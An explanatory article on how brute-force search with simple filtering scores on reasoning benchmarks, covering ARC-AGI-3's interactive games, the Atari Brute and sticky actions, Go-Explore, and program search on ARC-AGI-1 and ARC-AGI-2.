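# Brute-force search with simple filtering on interactive reasoning benchmarks

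## How interactive reasoning games work and why search can beat them

An interactive reasoning benchmark tests whether an agent, usually a computer program, can discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent gets no instructions. It sees a picture, chooses an action, sees the next picture, and has to work out from the changes what it controls and what counts as winning. Designers build these tests to measure how well a system copes with something new. Several programs have scored well by trying very large numbers of actions until a level ends, using a simple test to skip actions that look useless. Such a program never learns how the game works, so its score is hard to interpret as a measure of general intelligence.

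The main benchmark for this subject is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles published in 2019 by the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format in March 2025 but made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with games, first in a small preview in July 2025 and then in a full version in 2026. In the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI models of March 2026 score below 1% on games that people can solve. That gap has since closed. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model under standard conditions, and 99.9%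 when the model could carry its reasoning over from one turn to the next.

The series is based on the definition of intelligence in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the tasks. On this view, if two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that were not revealed in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with hard-coded knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet grants that other definitions may be equally valid and offers this one as a basis for building tests.

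ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's definition of intelligence by counting actions. An agent that solves a new game in a few moves ranks as more intelligent than one that needs thousands, and the benchmark's official score follows that principle. A brute-force program can complete levels, but the many actions it takes count against it.

### What the agent sees and does

Each game in the full benchmark has at least six levels, which the agent plays in order. After every action, the agent receives a frame, which is a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. If something on the screen moves by itself, the agent receives several frames as a short animation. Nothing changes between actions, so reaction speed doesn't matter. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only commands sent to the game as actions, not reasoning steps or calls to other software.

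The controls are up to five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell of the grid. Four of the keys correspond to up, down, left and right, and the fifth does something different in each game. Most games use only some of these controls. ARC Prize sends a list of the available ones with every frame, but the list doesn't include which cells respond to a click, so the agent has to find them itself. The action space, which is the number of choices at a given moment, therefore varies widely between games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) puts it at 4 for a preview game with arrow keys only, 4,096 for one with clicks only, and 4,100 for one with both.

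The games have four-character names that don't describe how they are played. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes two that serve as examples throughout. In ls20, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches a target, and brings it to the target. In vc33, the player clicks to shift volume between objects until each reaches a marked height. The designers allow only knowledge they consider basic to human thought, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, or that some objects pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

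Later levels add rules to the earlier ones. In the preview version of ls20, the first level requires basic movement and one change to the symbol's shape. The second adds items that refill the player's limited supply of steps, the third adds colour, and by the eighth the player sees only part of the map. The agent gets feedback only when it completes a level, so an agent one move short of the end gets the same response as one that has made no progress. Preview games have at most ten levels, so a whole playthrough gives at most ten rewards. Methods that learn from reward therefore have very little to learn from, while a search only needs to detect that a level has ended.

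### The vocabulary of search

Brute-force search means trying actions, or whole programs, in bulk until one succeeds, without a theory of why it should. The simplest version on vc33 clicks random cells until the level is over. Filtering uses a quick test to remove or postpone candidates before the search tries them. On vc33, a filter can skip clicks on empty background. ARC Prize observed that the program that won the 2025 preview contest began vc33 with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which places respond.

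It is safer for a filter to move candidates to the back of the queue than to delete them, because the filter relies on a guess about what matters. If the guess is wrong, deleting candidates may remove the solution, while postponing them only delays finding it.

A game is deterministic if the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome. In ls20, moving left from a given situation always leads to the same next situation, so an agent needs to try it only once to learn the result. A reset returns a level to its starting position. In the preview version of ls20, the level resets automatically when the agent runs out of steps, and the agent can also reset it with a command.

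Because the games are deterministic and can be reset, an agent can build a state graph, a map whose points are the situations seen so far and whose arrows are the actions that lead from one to another. ARC Prize's developers drew such a graph for the first level of ls20 and used it to calculate that a player who chooses actions at random wins the level with a probability of exactly 1 in 355. A person would give up long before making 355 attempts, but a program that can restart the level at will can easily make that many.

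### Why filtering pays, and where it stops paying

Suppose a level ends when the player clicks two particular objects in the right order. Each click can land on any of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so there are 4,096² = 16,777,216 possible sequences of two clicks. If the frame contains 20 objects, each a connected patch of a single colour, and the agent treats each patch as one place to click, the number of sequences falls to 20² = 400. Trying them all takes 800 clicks, not counting resets.

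The raw figures overstate the filter's benefit, because an object usually covers more than one cell and a click on any of them works. If both objects cover 16 cells, then 16 × 16 = 256 of the 16.8 million sequences win, and a random pair of clicks succeeds about once in 65,536 tries. Grouping the cells then improves the odds by a factor of about 160, rather than the 42,000 suggested by the raw figures. That still cuts the time to solve a level from hours to minutes. Rudakov and colleagues tested grouping on real games, allowing 4,000 actions per game. A purely random agent solved three levels across the three public preview games. With clicks grouped by object, the agent solved five levels on vc33 and two on ft09, a pattern-matching game, with no memory of where it had been.

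With *b* choices at each step and a solution *d* steps long, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences to consider. Filtering lowers *b* but cannot change *d*.

| Clicks in the solution | Sequences over 4,096 cells | Sequences over 20 objects | Clicks needed to try every filtered sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16.8 million | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 68.7 billion | 8,000 | 24,000 |
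| 4 | 281 trillion | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 64 million | 384 million |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 10 trillion | 102 trillion |

The preview contest gave each program eight hours at ten actions a second for three games, or 96,000 actions per game. That is enough to try every filtered sequence of three clicks but far too little for four. Each extra click multiplies the number of sequences by 20, so a budget twenty times larger reaches only about one click deeper. Faster hardware changes little, because even at the roughly 2,000 frames a second the games reach on a developer's own computer, the table's six-click search would take a little over two days and its ten-click search about 1,600 years.

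A state graph slows this growth because different sequences often lead to the same situation, so the work depends on the number of distinct situations rather than the number of routes through them. Ten presses of four arrow keys make 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, sequences, but on an open map a player who starts in the middle can reach only 221 different squares within ten steps. An agent that keeps a graph has to try each of the four keys once on each square, or 884 trials, plus the walking in between.

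The saving shrinks when several parts of a game vary independently, because their possibilities multiply. If the player on those 221 squares also carries a symbol with six possible shapes and four possible colours, there are 221 × 6 × 4 = 5,304 situations. Puzzles made of switches are worse, because each two-way switch doubles the number of arrangements. Nine two-colour tiles have 512 arrangements, and 25 have more than 33 million.

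Rudakov and colleagues ran a search with a state graph five times on each preview game. On ls20, it needed a median of 124 steps for the first level and about 3,200 for the second. It never solved the third, which introduces colour, and they attribute this failure to the size of the state space. On vc33, the search took 9 steps for the first level and about 69,000 for the sixth, an increase of several thousandfold. People need fewer than five actions for the first level and about fifty for the sixth, an increase of roughly tenfold. Later levels do not always take the search longer, however. It solved the seventh and eighth levels of vc33 in about 4,700 and 900 steps, which shows that a later level can have a small graph even if it requires more understanding from a human player.

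### What makes a game searchable

After the preview, ARC Prize conceded that some of its games had been "too friendly to random search". Five properties make a game easy for random search to beat.

- The rules are deterministic. If actions had random effects, a search would need many trials for every arrow on its map, and a path that worked once might fail the next time. The frame must also show everything that matters. Two situations that look identical but differ in some hidden way become a single point on the map, and its arrows then lead to the wrong places. The last level of the preview ls20, with its partly hidden map, breaks this condition. Determinism survived into the full benchmark, whose games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" in ARC Prize's own description.

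- Resets are free. A wrong move costs some actions and no lasting progress, because a reset in the middle of a level restarts that level and leaves the earlier ones won. (Two resets in a row restart the whole game.) Search therefore gets a long game in short pieces. Six levels with three-click solutions over 20 objects contain 6 × 8,000 = 48,000 sequences in all. A single level with an 18-click solution contains about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

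- There are few distinct states. A small map with one moving piece suits a state graph well, and a board of independent switches does not. What the agent counts as distinct matters too. A step counter in the corner of the screen changes with every action, and a program that fails to ignore it will take the same position for a new one each time.

- Solutions are short. ARC-AGI-3 has some short solutions by design, since the opening level of each game takes the place of instructions and has to be easy. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that random agents will sometimes stumble through it. Long solutions are less of an obstacle if the state graph is small, which is why the length of a level is a poor guide on its own.

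- The budget of actions is large. The 96,000 actions per game in the preview contest dwarf the fifty or so that a person spends on a long level of vc33. With a budget close to the human figure, most of the searches above would end before they had found out which objects respond to a click. Of the five properties this is the easiest for a benchmark designer to alter, since it belongs to the conditions of the test and the games themselves can stay as they are.

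## Atari games: memorised action sequences and the sticky-action rule

Search had already caused trouble for an earlier benchmark built from Atari video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented a platform of the same name for testing whether one AI method can handle many different tasks. It runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and collects points. It should do well on dozens of games without game-specific information. Unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3, Atari games advance without waiting for the player, at 60 frames a second, and most of them award points along the way.

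The platform was deterministic and started every game from the same state, so an agent could earn a high score by storing a good list of actions and replaying it without looking at the screen.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that this determinism was an unintended result of the hardware. The console had no source of true randomness, so programmers used a number generator that always began from the same value but advanced with every frame, including those of the title screen. A person takes an unpredictable time to start playing, so each game began at a different point in the generator's cycle. A computer agent starts on the same frame every time, so its games all begin at the same point.

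### How the Brute works

Some of the researchers behind the platform wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this determinism. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each point in the tree is a history, the complete list of actions and screens since the game began, and each branch is an action. The Brute repeats the following steps.

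1. Start a new game at the root of the tree. At each point, take the action with the highest known value, which is the largest number of further points that any stored line of play earns from there.
2. Now and then, take a random action instead. In the experiments the probability was 0.005/log(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier visits to that point. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.5% after one visit and 0.07% after a thousand.
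3. If the random action leads off the tree, no further action has a known value, so play at random until the game ends. Add the new line of play to the tree.
4. Work backwards from the last action to the first and update the value of each one.

The update in the last step is

*q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max<sub>*b*</sub> *q*(*h*′, *b*)

where *r* is the number of points that action *a* earned immediately after history *h*, *h*′ is the history that results, and the final term is the value of the best known action from there. Without noise, the value is a guaranteed minimum, because replaying the stored actions will earn those points again. New games can raise it but never lower it.

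The Brute can try only a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. Machado and colleagues gave it 50 million frames per game, or 10 million actions lasting five frames each. With 18 choices at each step, that is just enough to try every opening of five actions, which covers less than half a second of play. The Brute instead follows one promising sequence and varies it slightly. This works because, in most Atari games, the general direction of play matters much more than any single action. The method is cruder than a state graph because it keeps two routes to the same situation separate in its tree and doesn't use results from one to evaluate the other.

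Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents on five games. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST (Sarsa below) makes the same kind of estimate with a simpler formula, based on the relative positions of coloured patches. The researchers tested the agents on each game first without randomness and then with sticky actions, a form of randomness explained below. Each score is an average over the last 100 plays of the game during training.

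| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, no noise | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

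Without noise, the Brute won clearly on Asterix and scored about twice as much as either learner on Space Invaders, but it lost on the other three games. In an earlier comparison under different test conditions, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The small amount of noise added by sticky actions distinguished the Brute from the learners, which the original benchmark could not do. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while neither learner lost more than about a fifth on any game.

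### Sticky actions

Under the sticky-action rule, the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. If the agent chooses action *a* at frame *t*, the emulator carries out

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* with probability 1 − *ς*, or *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> with probability *ς*.

Machado and colleagues set *ς* to 0.25. The rule has no effect while the agent repeats an action, but each time the agent switches, the new action has a one-in-four chance of starting late.

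A memorised game therefore replays exactly only if every switch in the stored list happens on time. The probability of this is 0.75<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* switches, which is 5.6% for 10 switches, about 1 in 1.8 million for 50, and about 1 in 3 trillion for 100. Games in the experiments could last 3,600 actions. If only a tenth of those were switches, the chance of an exact replay would be about 1 in 10<sup>45</sup>.

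An inexact replay can still earn some points, which may be why the Brute kept over a third of its score on Beam Rider. But once the game departs from the stored sequence, the Brute has little basis for choosing actions, because its values are tied to complete histories and it has usually never seen the new one. An agent that reads the screen can respond to the new position. The delay itself is usually harmless, because the typical slip is a single frame, or a sixtieth of a second. With actions that last five frames, the emulator drops a new action only about once in a thousand switches (0.25<sup>5</sup>).

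The idea of randomly repeating actions came from Hausknecht and Stone, who tested three kinds of noise on two agents. One agent was developed without randomness and was known to memorise action sequences, and the other was developed with occasional random actions. A random delay at the start of the game hurt both agents' performance. Random actions during play ruined the memorising agent's performance even at a rate of 0.5%. Random repeats affected that agent as badly but had very little effect on the other.

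At the time, researchers usually relied on a weaker safeguard, making the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, often up to 30, before play began. After that the game was deterministic again, so a program could in principle store one sequence for each of the 31 possible starts. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that the delay has no effect in Freeway. They rejected fully random actions because in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop over the edge loses a life, however well the agent plays. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing before it reaches the edge.

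Sticky actions became a common standard. *Dopamine* (2018) describes research software that turns them on by default. In that software, they usually lower learning agents' scores somewhat but leave the better agent ahead.

### Go-Explore and the dispute over it

Sticky actions stop an agent from replaying a memorised game in the final test, but a developer can still search a noise-free copy of the game first and deal with the noise afterwards. Researchers at Uber AI Labs did this in 2018 with Go-Explore. Their main example was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores tombs full of traps and locked doors, and an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points. In Machado and colleagues' tests, DQN still averaged zero on this game after 200 million frames.

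*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) traces such failures to two weaknesses of earlier agents. They forgot promising places they had visited, and they took random actions on the way back, so they seldom reached a distant place twice. Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited places, returns to one without exploring on the way, and only then explores. The explorers later built for ARC-AGI-3 also record visited situations and return to those they have not finished exploring.

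The archive cannot hold every possible screen, so Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells. The first version shrank each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight brightness levels, and screens that looked the same at that size shared a cell. Go-Explore picks a cell at random, favouring those it has seldom visited, and returns to it instantly by loading a saved emulator state. It then takes 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before, so that the player moves in a consistent direction. It adds new cells to the archive with the actions that led to them. If Go-Explore reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

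This exploration phase produces a list of actions that works only without noise. A second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network to play from the screen, using the best lists as demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) introduced the training method, using a human's game as the demonstration. The network first practises from a point near the end of the demonstration, and the starting point moves back as the network improves. Sticky actions are on during this practice, so the network has to learn to recover when the game repeats its previous action.

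With cells based only on the shrunken screen, the final network averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The best earlier result under sticky actions was 11,618, and the human average is 4,753. When cells were based instead on the player's room, position, level and keys, which small hand-written programs read from the screen, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. These features multiplied the score by about 40, and they are the kind of built-in knowledge that Chollet's definition of intelligence adjusts for. *Intelligent Go-Explore*, a later extension of the method, treats this reliance on hand-designed rules as Go-Explore's main limitation, since someone has to decide which states to save and which to explore from.

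The first announcement, Lehman, Clune and Stanley's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018), drew objections within days. Its tests used the random delay at the start but no sticky actions, and its exploration phase had no noise. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), the games researcher Julian Togelius said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL [reinforcement learning] problem overboard" and simply searches, relying on a deterministic game that it can reset. This accurately describes the exploration phase, which uses random actions and no neural network. The researchers found that loading saved states let them solve the first level 45 times faster than returning to cells by replaying actions.

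Lehman and colleagues replied in December 2018 that critics were conflating two requirements, that the finished agent handle noise and that it face noise while it learns. They agreed with the first but argued that the second is often unnecessary, because developers usually train robots and similar systems in simulators, which they can make deterministic, and care only whether the result is reliable. They accepted that some agents must learn in the real world, and that they had not yet tested Go-Explore under such conditions. They also tested the existing networks with sticky actions and then trained new ones. The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, including those that Ecoffet and colleagues reported later.

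| Version of Go-Explore | Noise while exploring | Noise in the final test | Cells from the shrunken screen | Cells from room, position, level and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | No | Random delay at start | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, retested | No | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| New networks, trained with sticky actions | No | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2020 | No | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
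| 2020, returning by neural network | Yes | Sticky actions | – | 97,728 |

The retest supports the critics on one point, that the random delay had hidden how fragile the original networks were. Under sticky actions, they lost 45% and 85% of their scores. Training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in one case and about half in the other.

The last row is the most direct evidence on the objection about resets, because that version of Go-Explore loads no saved states. Instead, it trains a network to travel to the cell it has chosen, with noise present throughout. Its score of 97,728 is about an eighteenth of the best result with saved states, although it was still rising when training stopped. Determinism and resets therefore contributed a great deal to the record scores, but Go-Explore can beat earlier methods without them.

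### Noise and the speed of learning

Sticky actions test whether an agent responds to what is on the screen, but they don't limit how much it practises beforehand, and the score doesn't reflect the amount of practice. For the score of 43,791, Ecoffet and colleagues took demonstrations from ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, then trained the network for another 10 billion frames. At 60 frames a second, the 30 billion frames equal about 16 years of continuous play.

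Randomly repeating actions would also suit ARC-AGI-3's games poorly. A repeated action usually takes a fraction of a second in an Atari game, but in a turn-based puzzle it is a whole extra move, which could spoil a correct plan as easily as a memorised one.

In a separate rule, Machado and colleagues asked researchers to report an agent's average score after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so that readers could see how much practice it needed. The first checkpoint already comes after 46 hours of play. The ranking of agents can depend on the checkpoint. With sticky actions on throughout, DQN beat Sarsa on fewer than 20% of 60 games after 10 million frames, but the two were about level after 100 million.

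## The first ARC contest: searching through combinations of hand-written operations

The Brute and Go-Explore search through sequences of actions. The puzzles of the first ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, have no actions, but a program can search in much the same way through sequences of operations on a coloured grid. The solver sees a few example pairs of input and output grids, usually two to five, and must apply the rule behind them to a new input. Every cell of the output must be correct. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules use simple ideas such as counting, symmetry, or objects that fall until they hit something.

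The largest grid has 10<sup>900</sup> possible colourings, so guessing answers is hopeless. Guessing rules is much easier, because a solver can test them on the examples before it submits anything. It writes a candidate rule as a short program, runs it on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. A failed test uses only computing time, much like resetting a game without penalty.

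In 2020, the contest platform Kaggle hosted the first competition on these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams competed for $20,000 in prizes. Their programs had to solve 100 hidden puzzles, with three guesses for each test grid. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that used no machine learning.

### How icecuber's solver works

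The solver starts from a library of operations that Wind wrote by hand. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) counts 42 functions in 142 variants. For example, the function that erases a colour has ten variants, one for each colour. Every operation takes one grid and returns one grid.

The small puzzle below shows how the search uses such a library. In it, `g` is grey, `R` is red, `B` is blue and a dot is black.

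```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     g . . .       g . . .       g . . .
          . R B .       . R R .       . B . .
          . R B .       . B . .       . B R .
          . . . g       . . . g       . . . g

Output    B R           R R           ?
          B R           . B
```

Suppose the library has only four operations: erase the grey cells, delete every row and column that is entirely black, flip the grid from left to right, and rotate it by 180 degrees. The solver applies each operation to all three inputs at once, including the test input. Erasing, flipping and rotating each produce something new. Deleting black rows and columns changes nothing at this stage, because the grey corners leave no row or column entirely black. The solver already has these unchanged grids, so it does not store them again. It then applies the four operations to each new result, and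 repeats this until it has built sequences of up to four operations.

| Operations in a row | Possible sequences | New results after merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 3 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 |

The 340 sequences produce only 11 new results. For example, flipping twice restores the original, and erasing before a flip gives the same grids as erasing after it. Because the solver extends each distinct result only once, it carries out 44 operations instead of 340. It builds a state graph like the one for ls20, except that the points are sets of grids and the arrows are operations.

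The solver compares every stored result with the example outputs. Erasing the grey cells, deleting the black rows and columns, and flipping what remains reproduces both outputs. The solver has already applied these steps to the test input, so its answer is the stored result, which has black and blue in the top row and red and blue in the bottom row.

Example 1 alone would not have been enough to find this rule. Its coloured block looks the same upside down, so turning it by 180 degrees gives the same picture as flipping it. If example 2 had the same symmetry, two programs would fit, and they would give different answers to the test. When several programs fit, icecuber's solver ranks them by a measure of complexity, simplest first, and submits the top three. Preferring simpler programs makes sense because a complicated program has more ways to match a few examples by accident. If the ranking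 cannot separate two programs, as might happen here, the three guesses can cover both.

The full library allows 142<sup>4</sup>, or about 407 million, sequences of four operations and about 58 billion sequences of five. The solver stores up to 10 million results, according to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee. Restricting operations to a single grid also keeps the search small, since an operation that combined two grids could use any pair of stored results. The solver combines grids only at the end, if no result matches the examples exactly. It then picks the stored result that accounts for the most cells, adds others to cover the rest, and layers them.

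### What the solver had and had not learned

A program can reproduce every example in a puzzle and still give the wrong test answer. In *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022) ran icecuber's solver on 160 public puzzles about objects, with no time limit and one answer per puzzle. It reproduced all the examples in 79 puzzles but gave the right test answer in 64. Some of those 64 answers came from programs that did not reproduce every example, and the breakdown by type of puzzle implies that at least 20 of the 79 puzzles with exact matches failed on the test. On the puzzles it solved, the solver had stored an average of about 2.2 million results before it found the solution. Among so many candidates, some will fit two or three examples by coincidence.

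Xu and colleagues built a solver that needed far fewer candidates than icecuber's. It treats whole objects as units, much as the click filters for ARC-AGI-3 do, and always extends the result closest to the example outputs. It also uses the examples to filter operations. For instance, if the grey objects don't move in any example, the solver discards every operation that would move them. It solved 57 of the 160 puzzles, storing about 7,500 results on average. Without the filter, the average rose to about 12,100, so most of the reduction relative to icecuber's solver came from other parts of the design.

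Xu and colleagues note that Wind developed the hand-written library by first solving 200 ARC puzzles manually, so it contains a good deal of human knowledge about solving the puzzles. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this knowledge belongs to the developer and should count against the program's score.

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tested whether icecuber's solver could handle a concept in varied settings. They chose 16 concepts, such as copying and counting, and wrote ten new puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. The puzzles were deliberately easier than those in the contest. On average, people solved 91% of the test grids and the solver solved 51%. The solver's scores ranged from 77% for extending a line or shape to a boundary, where people scored 93%, to 23% for copying, where people scored 94%. This pattern suggests that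 the solver succeeds when its operations happen to suit the puzzle. Wind had drawn a similar conclusion, writing that the solution did not seem to bring "us closer to AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

### Nearly half the puzzles fell to someone's search

Together, the 2020 contestants solved far more puzzles than any one program did. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team, and that most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force program search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that exhaustive search might solve nearly half of the puzzles without the efficient abstract reasoning that the benchmark was meant to measure. If so, a rising score could reflect more computing power instead of a better method.

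The joint score overstates what a single search could have done in 2020. It counts every puzzle that any of hundreds of programs solved, and assumes that someone knows which program to trust on each one. The programs often solved different puzzles. According to Moskvichev and colleagues, the top two entries solved 21% and 19% of the puzzles individually and about 31% together, so they had only about nine puzzles in common. The second program had 50 operations and searched for good combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its most successful candidates.

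For a benchmark designer, however, the joint score is the more useful warning, because later contestants could merge the published libraries, add operations and run them on faster computers. They could also learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score, because the organisers used the same 100 in every contest up to 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores in that time.

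Progress was slow, and the best score was still about 34% in early 2024. It passed 50% later that year, when contestants used test-time training, in which a neural network trains further on the examples from the puzzle it has to solve.

### How ARC-AGI-2 made search harder

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 wanted it to be "less brute-forcible". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that they removed every puzzle the 2020 contestants had solved from the evaluation sets. They also looked for pairs of puzzles that one program could probably solve and kept only one of each pair. These changes make a library built from known puzzles less useful on new ones.

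The new puzzles combine more rules. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on where the previous one went. In a third, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines. Some puzzles include a key, in which small rectangles with different numbers of holes show which colour to give other shapes with the same number of holes.

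*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports an average rule depth of 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. If each step were one of icecuber's 142 operations, the extra 1.4 steps would multiply the number of sequences by about a thousand. Depth alone would not put these rules out of the solver's reach, since it can combine four operations. Rules that depend on context are a different problem. To stack shapes on the left or right according to a colour, a program needs a step that reads the colour and changes what happens next. A chain of fixed operations can do this only if someone has written that choice into one of them.

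The designers also checked that people could still solve the puzzles. They tested 407 volunteers on a larger pool of candidate puzzles and kept each one for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The volunteers took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle.

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues compared older systems on the hidden "semi-private" sets of both benchmarks. The last column below is the second score divided by the first.

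| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 winner | Brute-force program search | 17.0% | 1.6% | 9% |
| ARChitects, 2024 winner | Test-time training | 56.0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI reasoning model | 34.5% | 3.0% | 9% |
| o3 (medium) | OpenAI reasoning model | 53.0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | Anthropic language model | 21.2% | 0.9% | 4% |

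Icecuber's score on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to about two puzzles out of 120, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Brute force had clearly stopped working, but so had the other systems in the table. Icecuber kept at least as large a share of its score as they did, so the comparison cannot show that ARC-AGI-2 resists brute force in particular. The puzzle selection was also biased against Icecuber, because the designers had removed the puzzles that similar programs had solved.

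Neural systems soon did better on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on the private set. The winning team, NVARC from the chip company Nvidia, used test-time training and large amounts of artificial training data.

### AlexNot, a search guided by compression

In 2026, AlexNot, a program without any neural network, also scored well above the noise level. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports that it solved 16 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%). It used about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035.

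Like icecuber's solver, AlexNot looks for a program that turns the example inputs into the outputs. The main difference is how it decides which candidates to pursue. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, an idea known as the minimum description length principle. In its general form, the principle favours the program with the lowest value of

length of the program + length of the corrections its output still needs.

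A compression score gives credit for partial success. In the small puzzle above, erasing the grey cells and deleting the black rows and columns produces grids of the right size, with six of their eight cells wrong. Rotating the result by 180 degrees leaves four cells wrong, and flipping it instead leaves none. An exact check would reject the first two programs equally, but a compression score shows that the second is closer. The score also penalises memorising, because a program that lists the example outputs needs no corrections but is about as long as the outputs themselves, so it compresses nothing.

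AlexNot uses this score to guide an evolutionary search, which keeps a group of candidate programs, makes altered copies and carries the better ones forward. Pattern-matchers based on the core knowledge that ARC puzzles assume, such as movement, counting, and sameness and difference, direct the search towards likely programs. AlexNot returns a range of possible answers weighted by probability, which suits a benchmark that accepts two guesses.

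*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) had already used compression to find short descriptions of grids. It solved 29 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, also with 30 seconds for each. AlexNot solved a larger share of a much harder set of puzzles.

AlexNot is better described as guided search than as brute force, though this depends on how much guidance the term "brute force" allows. It tries programs in bulk and relies on knowledge that people wrote into it. But brute-force search, in the sense used here, has no theory of why a candidate should succeed, while AlexNot assumes that a program that describes the examples briefly has probably captured their rule. It uses this assumption throughout the search. icecuber's solver also prefers simplicity, but it applies that preference only at the end, after building up its results without regard to how promising they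 are.

ARC Prize accepts that brute force could eventually solve ARC puzzles with unlimited resources, and since ARC-AGI-2 it has reported a cost alongside every score. But a limit on cost would have excluded an early version of OpenAI's o3 long before it excluded icecuber's brute-force search. Icecuber's solver was cheap to run, taking an average of 77 seconds on the puzzles it solved in tests by Xu and colleagues, while the early o3 cost an estimated $200 to $20,000 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

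Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on a par with the top three entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The score is close to third place but little more than half of NVARC's. It also comes from public puzzles, which developers can study while they build a system, whereas the contest entries were scored on hidden ones. AlexNot and NVARC's system together scored 31.53% on the contest's hidden leaderboard set, which is a stronger result. NVARC's system alone scored 24.03% on a different hidden set, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added.

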